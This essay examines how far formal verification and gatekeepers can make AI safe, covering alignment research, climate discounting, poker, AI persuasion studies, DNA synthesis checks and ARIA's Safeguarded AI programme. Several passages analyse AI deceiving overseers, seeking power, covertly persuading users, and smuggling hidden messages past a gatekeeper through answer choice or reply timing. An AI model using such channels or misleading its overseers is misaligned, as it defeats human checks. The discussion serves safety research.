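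Experts often disagree about which research deserves support. Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found almost no agreement between reviewers of the same application (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more if the sample had included some bad applications.

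Lean experts are debating what mathematicians should do next, and they can disagree about this even if all their proofs are correct. Some AI enthusiasts want to formalize all of mathematics as soon as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal but warns that a rushed effort would waste resources at best, and would more likely do lasting damage. Krippendorf and colleagues raise a related concern about physics, where AI systems are better at writing proofs than at choosing definitions that others can build on.

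The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what this means for AI safety in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and many researchers hope that AI will do much of it. People would then have to judge the AI's work, even when the AI might be trying to mislead them.

Carlsmith argues that how hard research is to judge depends on the type of work. The easiest work to judge has a numerical measure of success, such as how often a monitor catches planted sabotage. Ordinary experiments are harder to judge, but scientists have long experience of criticising and repeating them. Conceptual work is the hardest, as it relies on arguments that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle. Examples include deciding which dangers matter most and what evidence would show that a powerful AI is safe to release.

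People can judge such work by examining the output, perhaps with help from other AI systems that look for flaws, or by examining the process that produced it, such as how the AI was trained and whether it appears to be honest. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using its results to make AI systems easier to understand and trust. That could help people judge conceptual work too, although someone still has to decide which experiments would be informative.

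### Grading judgment by its results

People can arguably grade judgment even when they can't specify it. An AI could predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, and a program could score the predictions. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Honest forecasts get the lowest penalty on average. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% has an expected penalty of 0.25.

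This already works for some scientific judgments. Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined four projects in which researchers bet on whether published findings would replicate. The market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the 103 findings. The researchers evidently knew something about which results to trust, even if they couldn't have written it down as a rule.

A finding can replicate and still be unimportant. Judging a choice of research direction requires waiting to see what comes of it, which can take decades. The University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó in 1995, after she failed to win grants for her work on messenger RNA. That work led to Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and a Nobel Prize in 2023.

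We would also need many results. Suppose 30% of the projects one adviser recommends succeed, compared with 20% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, we would need about 290 finished projects from each. An AI could suggest that many in an afternoon, but laboratories would need years to complete them. Projects that nobody chose would never produce a result.

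Researchers could test an AI's predictions about research sooner by training it only on papers published before, say, 2010 and asking it which directions would succeed, since they already know the answers. But they would have to define success, perhaps by counting citations, which partly measure what was fashionable. In alignment research, if the question is whether a much more capable AI would turn against people, the evidence needed to check the answer may also come too late to be useful.

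## Whether the most consequential decisions are the least formalizable

The choice of a research direction is much harder to check than a proof, and it determines which proofs anyone attempts. Other fields have the same pattern. A grid operator can prove that tomorrow's plan is close to the cheapest possible, but the plan can use only existing power stations. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023 after decades of political argument, so no daily plan can now include them. Skeptics of formal checking can generalize from this pattern.

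### The argument in steps

1. High-level decisions set the goals and limits that lower-level tasks take as given.
2. A mistake at a high level affects every task below it, so it does more damage than a mistake lower down.
3. People disagree about the goals of high-level decisions, so those decisions have no agreed specification.
4. The outcomes depend on how people react, so those decisions have no trustworthy world model either.
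5. Therefore, the most consequential decisions are the least formalizable.

Simon, Gorry and Morton, and Rittel and Webber had already made much of this argument between them. But the conclusion also depends on a claim none of them made, that mistakes in higher-level decisions can do more damage.

### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

In 2019, Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made a related argument about which goals people can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants has no such result to measure, at least not soon. Machine learning is good at trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. For example, a police force might use AI to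 reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. He thought people would correct such measures for a while, but that the corrections would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning.

Some readers thought people would do better than that, because they would soon catch an AI that cut reported crime by making the report form longer, and because AI might also improve human reasoning. In a comment on Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Donald Hobson argued that almost any measurable goal becomes dangerous if a system pursues it hard enough. Education and cleaning up lead pollution both reduce crime, but so would rewiring people's brains, and Hobson saw no sharp line between these methods. Christiano later said he regards the catastrophic versions of his scenario as cases of AI systems seeking power against people's wishes, which is the main way the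 problem would become permanent.

His argument also suggests that successful formal checking carries a risk. If a city can prove properties of its bus timetable but not of its housing policy, it may put more effort into the timetable and judge itself by the results.

### A trillion dollars of damage in a hundred years

Climate economists write equations for emissions, warming, damage and growth, and a computer finds the path of emissions with the best total result. A checker could confirm the calculation, but someone has to decide how to weigh damage in a hundred years against spending today.

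Economists do this with a discount rate. At a rate of r, D dollars of damage in t years is worth D/(1 + r)ᵗ dollars today. In 2006 the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK Treasury, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended "decisively" on a discount rate near zero.

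Two years later, the philosopher John Broome compared the two economists in Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change*. He gave Stern's rate as 1.4% and Nordhaus's as roughly 6%. A rate of 5.5% is closer to a version of Nordhaus's model from 2007. With annual compounding, a trillion dollars of damage in a hundred years has these values today:

| Discount rate | Who has used it | Value today |
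|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $249 billion |
| 2% | US government guidance, 2023 | $138 billion |
| 3% | US government guidance, 2003 (lower rate) | $52 billion |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus's 2007 model, approximately | $4.7 billion |
| 7% | US government guidance, 2003 (higher rate) | $1.2 billion |

On these figures, Stern could justify spending about 50 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage.

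A common formula for the discount rate is r = δ + ηg, where g is the expected growth in consumption per person and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The term δ discounts future people's well-being just because it comes later. Stern used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives a rate of 1.4%. His 0.1% allows for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus's 2007 model used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η. With growth of 2%, the rate is 5.5%.

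Events will show whether a growth forecast was right, but they can't show whether a child's death in a hundred years matters less than a child's death now. Economists who favour higher discount rates often take them from financial markets, to avoid imposing their own ethics on the public. Broome objects that markets mostly reflect impatience. People who borrow heavily at 30 don't usually believe that their well-being at 70 matters less. *Philosophy protects the climate* (Broome, 2025) calls this branch of economics "in effect applied ethics".

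The experts disagree less than this dispute suggests. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 economists. Their recommended discount rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues) put the same questions to 29 philosophers. Only 15 gave any numbers, but of those who gave a range, all except one accepted 2%. The two groups often had different reasons, so people may be able to agree on a number without agreeing on the ethics behind it.

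Governments don't have to accept the number, though. US agencies have judged regulations using an estimate of the damage from each extra ton of carbon dioxide. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives the estimate's history. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the Environmental Protection Agency put the damage at $1 to $8. In 2023, under Biden, it put the damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at $140 to $380. The later estimate used lower discount rates and newer research, and counted damage worldwide instead of only in the United States. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop using the estimate except where the law requires it, according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025).

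Agreeing on a discount rate doesn't resolve whether Americans should count damage to other countries. Broome adds that even a correct comparison of costs and benefits wouldn't settle what to do. If you and your friends would enjoy an all-night party more than your neighbour would suffer from it, you still might not have the right to keep her awake.

### Poker, airport patrols and war

If the rules are fixed, a strategy can have a certificate, meaning a proven limit on how much it can lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose you play rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. Your opponent's best reply is to play paper every time, which wins 40% of games and loses 30%. With £1 at stake, you lose 10p a game on average, and no opponent can make you lose more. Playing each option a third of the time reduces this loss to zero.

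In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta did the same calculation for heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players, fixed bet sizes and more than 300 trillion decision points. They computed a strategy and then the best possible reply to it. On average, that reply wins less than a thousandth of the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, or about a penny if the big blind is £10. Someone who played it for 12 hours a day for 70 years still couldn't be statistically confident of coming out ahead.

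The calculation is possible because the rules list every move, the odds of drawing each card are known exactly, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. With three or more players, a strategy like this no longer guarantees a result, because the others can combine against you, even by accident. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, but its makers could not give a comparable bound.

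Some real security problems are enough like games for this mathematics to help. Suppose one patrol has to guard two airport terminals, and an attack on an unguarded terminal would do 3 units of damage at A and 1 at B. If the patrol spends a randomly chosen three-quarters of its time at A, the expected damage from an attack is 0.75 at either terminal. In 2007, Los Angeles airport began using a program based on such calculations to randomize its police checkpoints. The bound on expected damage applies only to the targets included in the calculation, so here it does not cover an attack on the car park.

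In war and diplomacy, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An American model of the confrontation would not have included the most dangerous reply, which was to fire that torpedo. The crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, an option that a model with only "attack" and "back down" would also have left out. Governments may also be unsure what they want, or change their minds during a crisis, and then the model has no stable score to maximize.

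### How persuasive AI is

Persuasion matters to the argument because it can influence the people who set the goals. Researchers also have no agreed test for it, since they have not settled on a definition of manipulation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

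AI did better than every group of humans in the first three experiments:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

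In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6p on average, and the AI by 21.3p.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

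When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

People also have to be willing to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

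The single conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved it by 1 point, which was indistinguishable from zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a slight effect. The chatbot had few chances to persuade, because it brought up the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, since the researchers estimate that even users who received the arguments moved only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

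Users whose chatbots had the secret instruction were slightly more likely to call their chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also point out that secret persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Independent auditors could therefore send it the same questions over several months and look for changes in its answers.

These results are reassuring about the risk that a company could quietly shift public opinion through a popular chatbot, but less so about the risk that an AI could sway a minister who asks it which policy to adopt. The minister's conversation is already about the decision, and it may be long and full of information, like the ones in which AI beat the debaters. Neither experiment tested officials, who may know more about the subject and be harder to persuade.

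### Low-level tasks that can cause disasters

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from tasks that are simple to specify but have terrible consequences if they fail. A nuclear reactor's protection system might have four pressure sensors and shut the reactor down whenever at least two read above a limit, so that one broken sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one. Around 1990, Canada's regulator delayed the licence for the Darlington nuclear station until engineers had checked its shutdown software against a mathematical specification.

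Cryptographic software is similar. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in a program that protected about half a million websites. A computer could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive tens of thousands of bytes of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. A rule against returning more data than the sender supplied would have excluded the bug. Engineers have since proved much stronger properties of cryptographic code that web browsers use. No high-level decision was at fault, so the claim that mistakes do more damage at higher levels is false as a general rule.

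In particular cases, though, the most consequential decision is often the one that is hardest to formalize. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling, and the fuel melted from its remaining heat. In 2008 the plant's owner had received an estimate that a tsunami could reach over 15 metres, far above what the plant could withstand, but had not acted on it. The shutdown met its specification, but the disaster came from a management decision about how much protection to pay for.

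### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on its goal

A decision can sometimes be checked formally even when people dispute its goal. Suppose a project costs $40 billion today and prevents a trillion dollars of damage in a hundred years. It is worth the cost at any discount rate below about 3.3%, so people who favour 1%, 2% and 3% can all support it, and a checker can confirm this without anyone choosing a rate. If the project costs $100 billion, it breaks even at about 2.3%. Those who favour 3% would then reject it, and the group would have to settle their disagreement. This example takes the damage estimate as given and leaves out Broome's question of who has the right to impose costs on whom.

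Adversaries can also agree on limits when they share almost no goals. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and inspectors visited bases to check. Neither side had to accept the other's view of what the weapons were for. But the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so a country could have deployed more than 1,550 warheads and still stayed within the limit.

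People do disagree about goals, but a checker can still identify the proposals that every side has reason to accept. For the other proposals, someone has to choose between the sides.

### Limits on action and limits on advice

Proponents of formal checking can also reply that people don't need to specify good advice if they can specify what an AI may do. For example, a gatekeeper could stop an AI from transferring money, launching weapons or changing its own software, regardless of what it recommends.

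This works well for actions an AI takes directly, but it doesn't cover actions an AI persuades people to take. In the donation experiment, the AI had no access to anyone's money, so it would have complied with a rule against transferring funds, yet people still gave away an extra 21p of each pound.

A gatekeeper could limit the advice itself without judging whether it is good. Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply. A program can enforce both limits exactly, and together they removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. A rule that allowed only true claims would probably achieve less, because an AI can still persuade people by choosing which true claims to include. But even with the limits on length and speed, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best human debaters, and one AI system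 can talk to millions of people at once.

Some proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggest a much tighter limit, accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then influence the reader only by supplying that answer or refusing. If 1,024 nurse rotas were equally good, the AI's choice among them could carry a hidden message of at most 10 bits, about enough for two letters. A 300-word briefing with just two options for each word could carry 300 bits, even before the AI decided which facts to mention.

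Outcomes therefore depend most on people's reactions in advice, diplomacy and persuasion, and much less in a reactor's shutdown system. Better AI might predict those reactions more accurately, but people would then have to trust the predictions of the system they were trying to check. Tight limits on what an AI may write would reduce that problem, but they would also rule out the long, detailed answer a minister wants when asking for a full briefing.

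## Estimates of how much risk lies outside formal checking

People who debate guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) disagree about how much dangerous activity a checker could cover. One proponent thinks the approach could handle any problem people want solved, while one skeptic thinks it would miss most or all of the gravest threats. Nobody has measured this, and the two sides use different units, such as economic value, threats, failures or tasks.

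Estimates can differ greatly depending on whether they count tasks or potential losses. Suppose a company uses AI for ten tasks. Nine of them have formal specifications, and a mistake in any one could cost up to £1 million. The tenth is advising the board on mergers, where a mistake could cost £91 million. A checker then covers 90% of the tasks but only 9% of the potential losses.

### What proponents think a checker could cover

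The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes the broadest claim, that an AI could solve any problem people want solved even if it accepted only formal specifications and had to return a proof with every solution. He would have a gatekeeper check the proofs instead of verifying the AI itself, which he agrees is probably impractical for today's large models.

Omohundro argues that engineers already simplify a complicated world until they can design for it, and that chip designers follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. That is a good reason to expect specifications for chips and similar products. But a claim about "any problem" would also have to cover the decision whether to close the Royal Free maternity unit, in which people disagreed about what a good result was.

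Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, claims much less. She expects the approach to work best for non-chaotic systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out. For example, nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle. But if each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling one at a given moment, the number boiling one will almost always be between about 9,700 and 10,300. This range holds only if the households act independently, which they don't at half-time in a televised cup final, when many viewers boil kettles at once.

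Ammann considers AI systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but couldn't discover new physics by computation alone. She wants to contain these systems while people use them, rather than give them good goals. She also argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage because people could build each of them with the same method, but she doesn't estimate how broad that coverage would be.

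### ARIA's figures for economic value

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has published some numbers. It funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple, the lead author of the GS AI paper, set up to demonstrate a gatekeeper in practice. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, imagines rivals who can either race ahead with unconstrained AI or use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He thinks they could rationally agree on the safer path if two conditions hold:

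- it takes less than 15 years to make unconstrained AI safe to release;
- in the meantime, constrained AI delivers more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI would.

Dalrymple marks three points on a chart of these two quantities. The "value kept overall" column below follows from his discount rate of 5.33% a year, assuming unconstrained AI would be worth the same amount every year.

| Point on the chart | Years of constraint | Value kept during those years | Value kept overall | Situation |
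|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people see it now (2024) | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock: cooperation isn't worth it |
| How they would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt: cooperating pays if the others cooperate |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | 68% | Stag hunt |

The overall figures are much higher than 3%, 6% and 20% because the constraints eventually end. At this discount rate, the first ten years account for about 41% of all future value and the later years for 59%. Keeping 20% of the first part and all of the second gives about 68%.

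Dalrymple's appendix uses 16.9% instead of 20% for the "reality" point, and a caption there has 16.6%. He calculates an overall value of about 66% from the 16.9%, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The length of the wait matters more. With 5% of the value for 15 years, the overall figure is 49%. Raising the 5% to 20% increases it to 57%, but cutting the wait to 10 years increases it to 62%.

One reader took the 5% condition as a 95% "safety tax" and doubted that people would accept it without worldwide enforcement. Another pointed out that the loss would be temporary. Both are right, since a company or country that expected to win the race would be tempted to avoid even a temporary loss of that size. In Dalrymple's model, the temptation to race also depends on how likely unconstrained AI is to cause a disaster. If the risk is low, each side gains by racing even though both would be better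 off cooperating, but if it is very high, neither wants to race.

These percentages are assumptions in a simple model, and two of the three describe what people believe. Dalrymple doesn't derive them from a list of industries or tasks. They also measure value rather than danger, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that formal checking would remove 20% of the risk.

### Dickson on threats and Mars missions

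Andrew Dickson, a critic of GS AI, expects no strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model, which he says include "most or all" of those that matter most. He thinks the worst threats involve AI systems interacting with people, so a precise model would have to include human bodies and minds. On misinformation, he argues that nobody can know in advance whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

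Much of the dispute is about how precise a model has to be. Ammann replies that a sound overapproximation is enough, and that a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of failure. Dickson mainly attacks promises of zero failures, so some of his criticism doesn't apply to this weaker aim. But Ammann's reply helps more with machines than with misinformation, whose effects depend on how readers react.

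Dickson also doubted that AI would help much before it became superintelligent. He expected it to get better at proofs, but not at building models and specifications. His forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for small software functions.

Dickson's only number for the share of risk outside formal checking comes from space flight. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing, but their guarantee covered only the code. Dickson concludes that even perfect verification of that kind would leave 80% of the risk.

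Out of 100 missions, 50 would fail, ten of them because of software. Perfect software would raise the number of successes from 50 to 60, provided nothing else went wrong on those ten.

The 20% figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what verification might achieve. Verification might achieve less, because software can meet its specification and still crash a spacecraft. Investigators concluded that the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. The software's written requirements hadn't described that false signal. Verification might also achieve more, because engineers can prove things about motion as well as code, as they have for trains and aircraft.

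The figure also doesn't apply to other fields. A spacecraft can fail because of a faulty valve or a dust storm, whereas a smart contract is only code. The figure matches the share of serious contract bugs that automatic tools couldn't detect, but this is a coincidence, because those were all software bugs.

### Hatfield-Dodds on the work left over

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he gives three reasons:

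- AI models are far too large to verify;
- the world is complicated and partly unknown, so a proof of safety only moves the difficulty into the world model;
- ordinary software, verified or not, won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

GS AI's proponents largely accept the first point. The third is the most relevant to how much risk lies outside formal checking. If verified software can't do some valuable work, people will use unverified AI for it. Hatfield-Dodds says someone has to deal with the risks of this "residual", but he doesn't estimate its size.

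He later added that proponents talk about narrow, well-understood fields when asked whether GS AI is feasible, but about the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. This is a fair criticism of the debate as a whole, although he acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the main paper was less than a year old and that several projects were under way.

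Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (generating programs automatically), asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used powerful AI only where a checker can confirm that an answer is correct and that it is the only correct one. The commenter didn't offer a figure, but requiring a single correct answer would exclude even most nurse rotas.

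The same commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One reader suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate anyone. A checker could easily enforce such a limit, but nobody knows what it should be. The limit probably also depends on time, since a thousand hostile bits in one minute could be more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. An AI might also send extra information through how long it takes to answer.

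### Three ways to check a DNA order

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, so someone might use one, with an AI's help, to produce a dangerous virus. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed machines that provably can't do this. They and their critics, who called the idea hopeless, were describing different checks.

The hardest version of the check would predict whether a given sequence could harm people. Dickson argues that this requires simulating the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data for such a simulation are also out of reach. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about a million times as much. Hatfield-Dodds says such a check would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

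Ammann suggests an easier question, whether the virus could get into a human cell at all. A program would check whether each viral protein could interact with each protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If a virus made ten proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body.

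This would be a sound overapproximation only if harm always required entering a cell and the calculations never missed a possible route. Some viruses need several proteins acting together to get in, so checking pairs might not be enough. The check would also block some useful products, such as gene therapies that work by entering cells. Ammann would therefore combine it with a store of antibodies against each threatening protein, and refuse to make DNA only where no antibody could be found. She says this is too hard with current capabilities.

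Omohundro says that he and Tegmark assumed a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would refuse everything else, and that they never meant to predict harm. Software can check an order against a list almost instantly, and the specification takes one line. The hard engineering problem is preventing tampering with the machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. In response, Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware.

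| What the machine checks | What the check needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sequence could harm people | A model of the virus and the human body | Far beyond current science |
| Whether a virus could enter a human cell | A reliable model of how proteins interact | Blocks some medicines and misses other kinds of harm |
| Whether the sequence is on an approved list | The list and a tamper-proof machine | Blocks every sequence nobody has approved |

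With an approved list, the board still has to answer the difficult question of what is harmful, and it has no formal test for doing so. The list could also slow research, because it can include only a tiny fraction of what a biologist might want to try. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of just 50 DNA letters.

Dickson is right that nobody can prove a new sequence harmless to people, but engineers could build a machine that makes only approved sequences, as Omohundro argues. Anyone estimating how much biological risk a checker could cover has to decide which of these checks to count and how much useful research people would give up for that coverage.

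### The estimates side by side

| Source | What it counts | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Problems people want solved | All can be posed formally | Argument from engineering practice |
| Ammann | Fields of use | Well-understood, predictable systems, but not chatbots | Argument about what scientists can model |
| Dalrymple | Economic value of unconstrained AI that people keep while the constraints last | 3% or 6% as people see it, 17–20% in reality | Assumptions in a model of rivalry |
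| Dickson | The most serious AI threats | Most or all lie outside | Argument from examples |
| Dickson | Failure risk of Mars missions | About 80% lies outside | An analysis of past failures |
| Hatfield-Dodds | Work that machine learning does best | An unspecified "residual" lies outside | Argument about competition |

These estimates can't be averaged, and some don't conflict. Ammann and Dickson could both be right if formal checking can cover most valuable industrial control but misses most of the gravest threats. Omohundro and Dickson disagree largely because Omohundro lets people choose an easier specification, such as the approved list, while Dickson asks for a proof that nothing harmful will happen.

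No published study appears to count occupational tasks by whether people could formally specify them. In the best-known large count, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), people and GPT-4 instead judged whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. The tasks came from a US government database that lists about 19,000 of them in roughly 1,000 occupations. The study estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

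The number of tasks on which a language model saves time doesn't show how many a checker could handle. A language model can save time on a condolence letter, but no formal test can determine whether the letter is kind. A count of tasks is also a poor measure of risk, because it leaves out how much damage a mistake could do.

Nobody appears to have sorted a catalogue of AI threats by formal specifiability either. Threats are even harder to count than tasks because people can divide them up as they like, for example by counting "biological attack" as one threat or as fifty.

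### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

ARIA's programme might have replaced some of these assumptions with evidence. Dalrymple planned to build a gatekeeper and show that it could improve a real operation, such as balancing a grid or managing a supply chain. He looked for problems that scientists understood in principle, that weren't too sensitive to small changes, and that people already handled approximately. These criteria are close to Ammann's description of where GS AI works best, so even a success would have provided little evidence about the harder cases.

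In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general AI systems would soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to fund, so it made more sense to build better tools for them, including a trusted program to check their proofs.

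ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. Dalrymple had hoped to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper with much less risk than if the public were given a general-purpose chatbot. That plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not release AI with dangerous uses to the public. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says ARIA dropped the funding because the speed of progress had disproved this hypothesis.

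Ammann took over as programme director and published a new thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so she moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. An international agreement to use gatekeepers had also become less likely to be reached in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The new thesis doesn't repeat the 5% condition or the chart.

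The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and unusually good prospects. It has a precedent in HACMS, the American project that protected a drone and a helicopter from hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware already in use, including code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet rather than dedicated wires.

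This change weakens the case that gatekeepers could contain the most powerful AI, since that requires the companies that build it to cooperate. It doesn't show that gatekeepers fail in physical systems, because ARIA cancelled the main trials before they began. Verified infrastructure can help even if AI companies don't cooperate. A power station with secure software is harder to attack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI that has escaped its owners' control.

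It also changes what an estimate should measure, from how much useful work AI could do behind a gatekeeper under the old plan to how many of an attacker's options verified software would remove under the new one. Verified software will remove fewer options wherever attackers can deceive an employee instead of breaking the code, as they did at Drift Protocol.

Some work on physical systems continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and may open another funding round for applications in 2027, the programme's final year.
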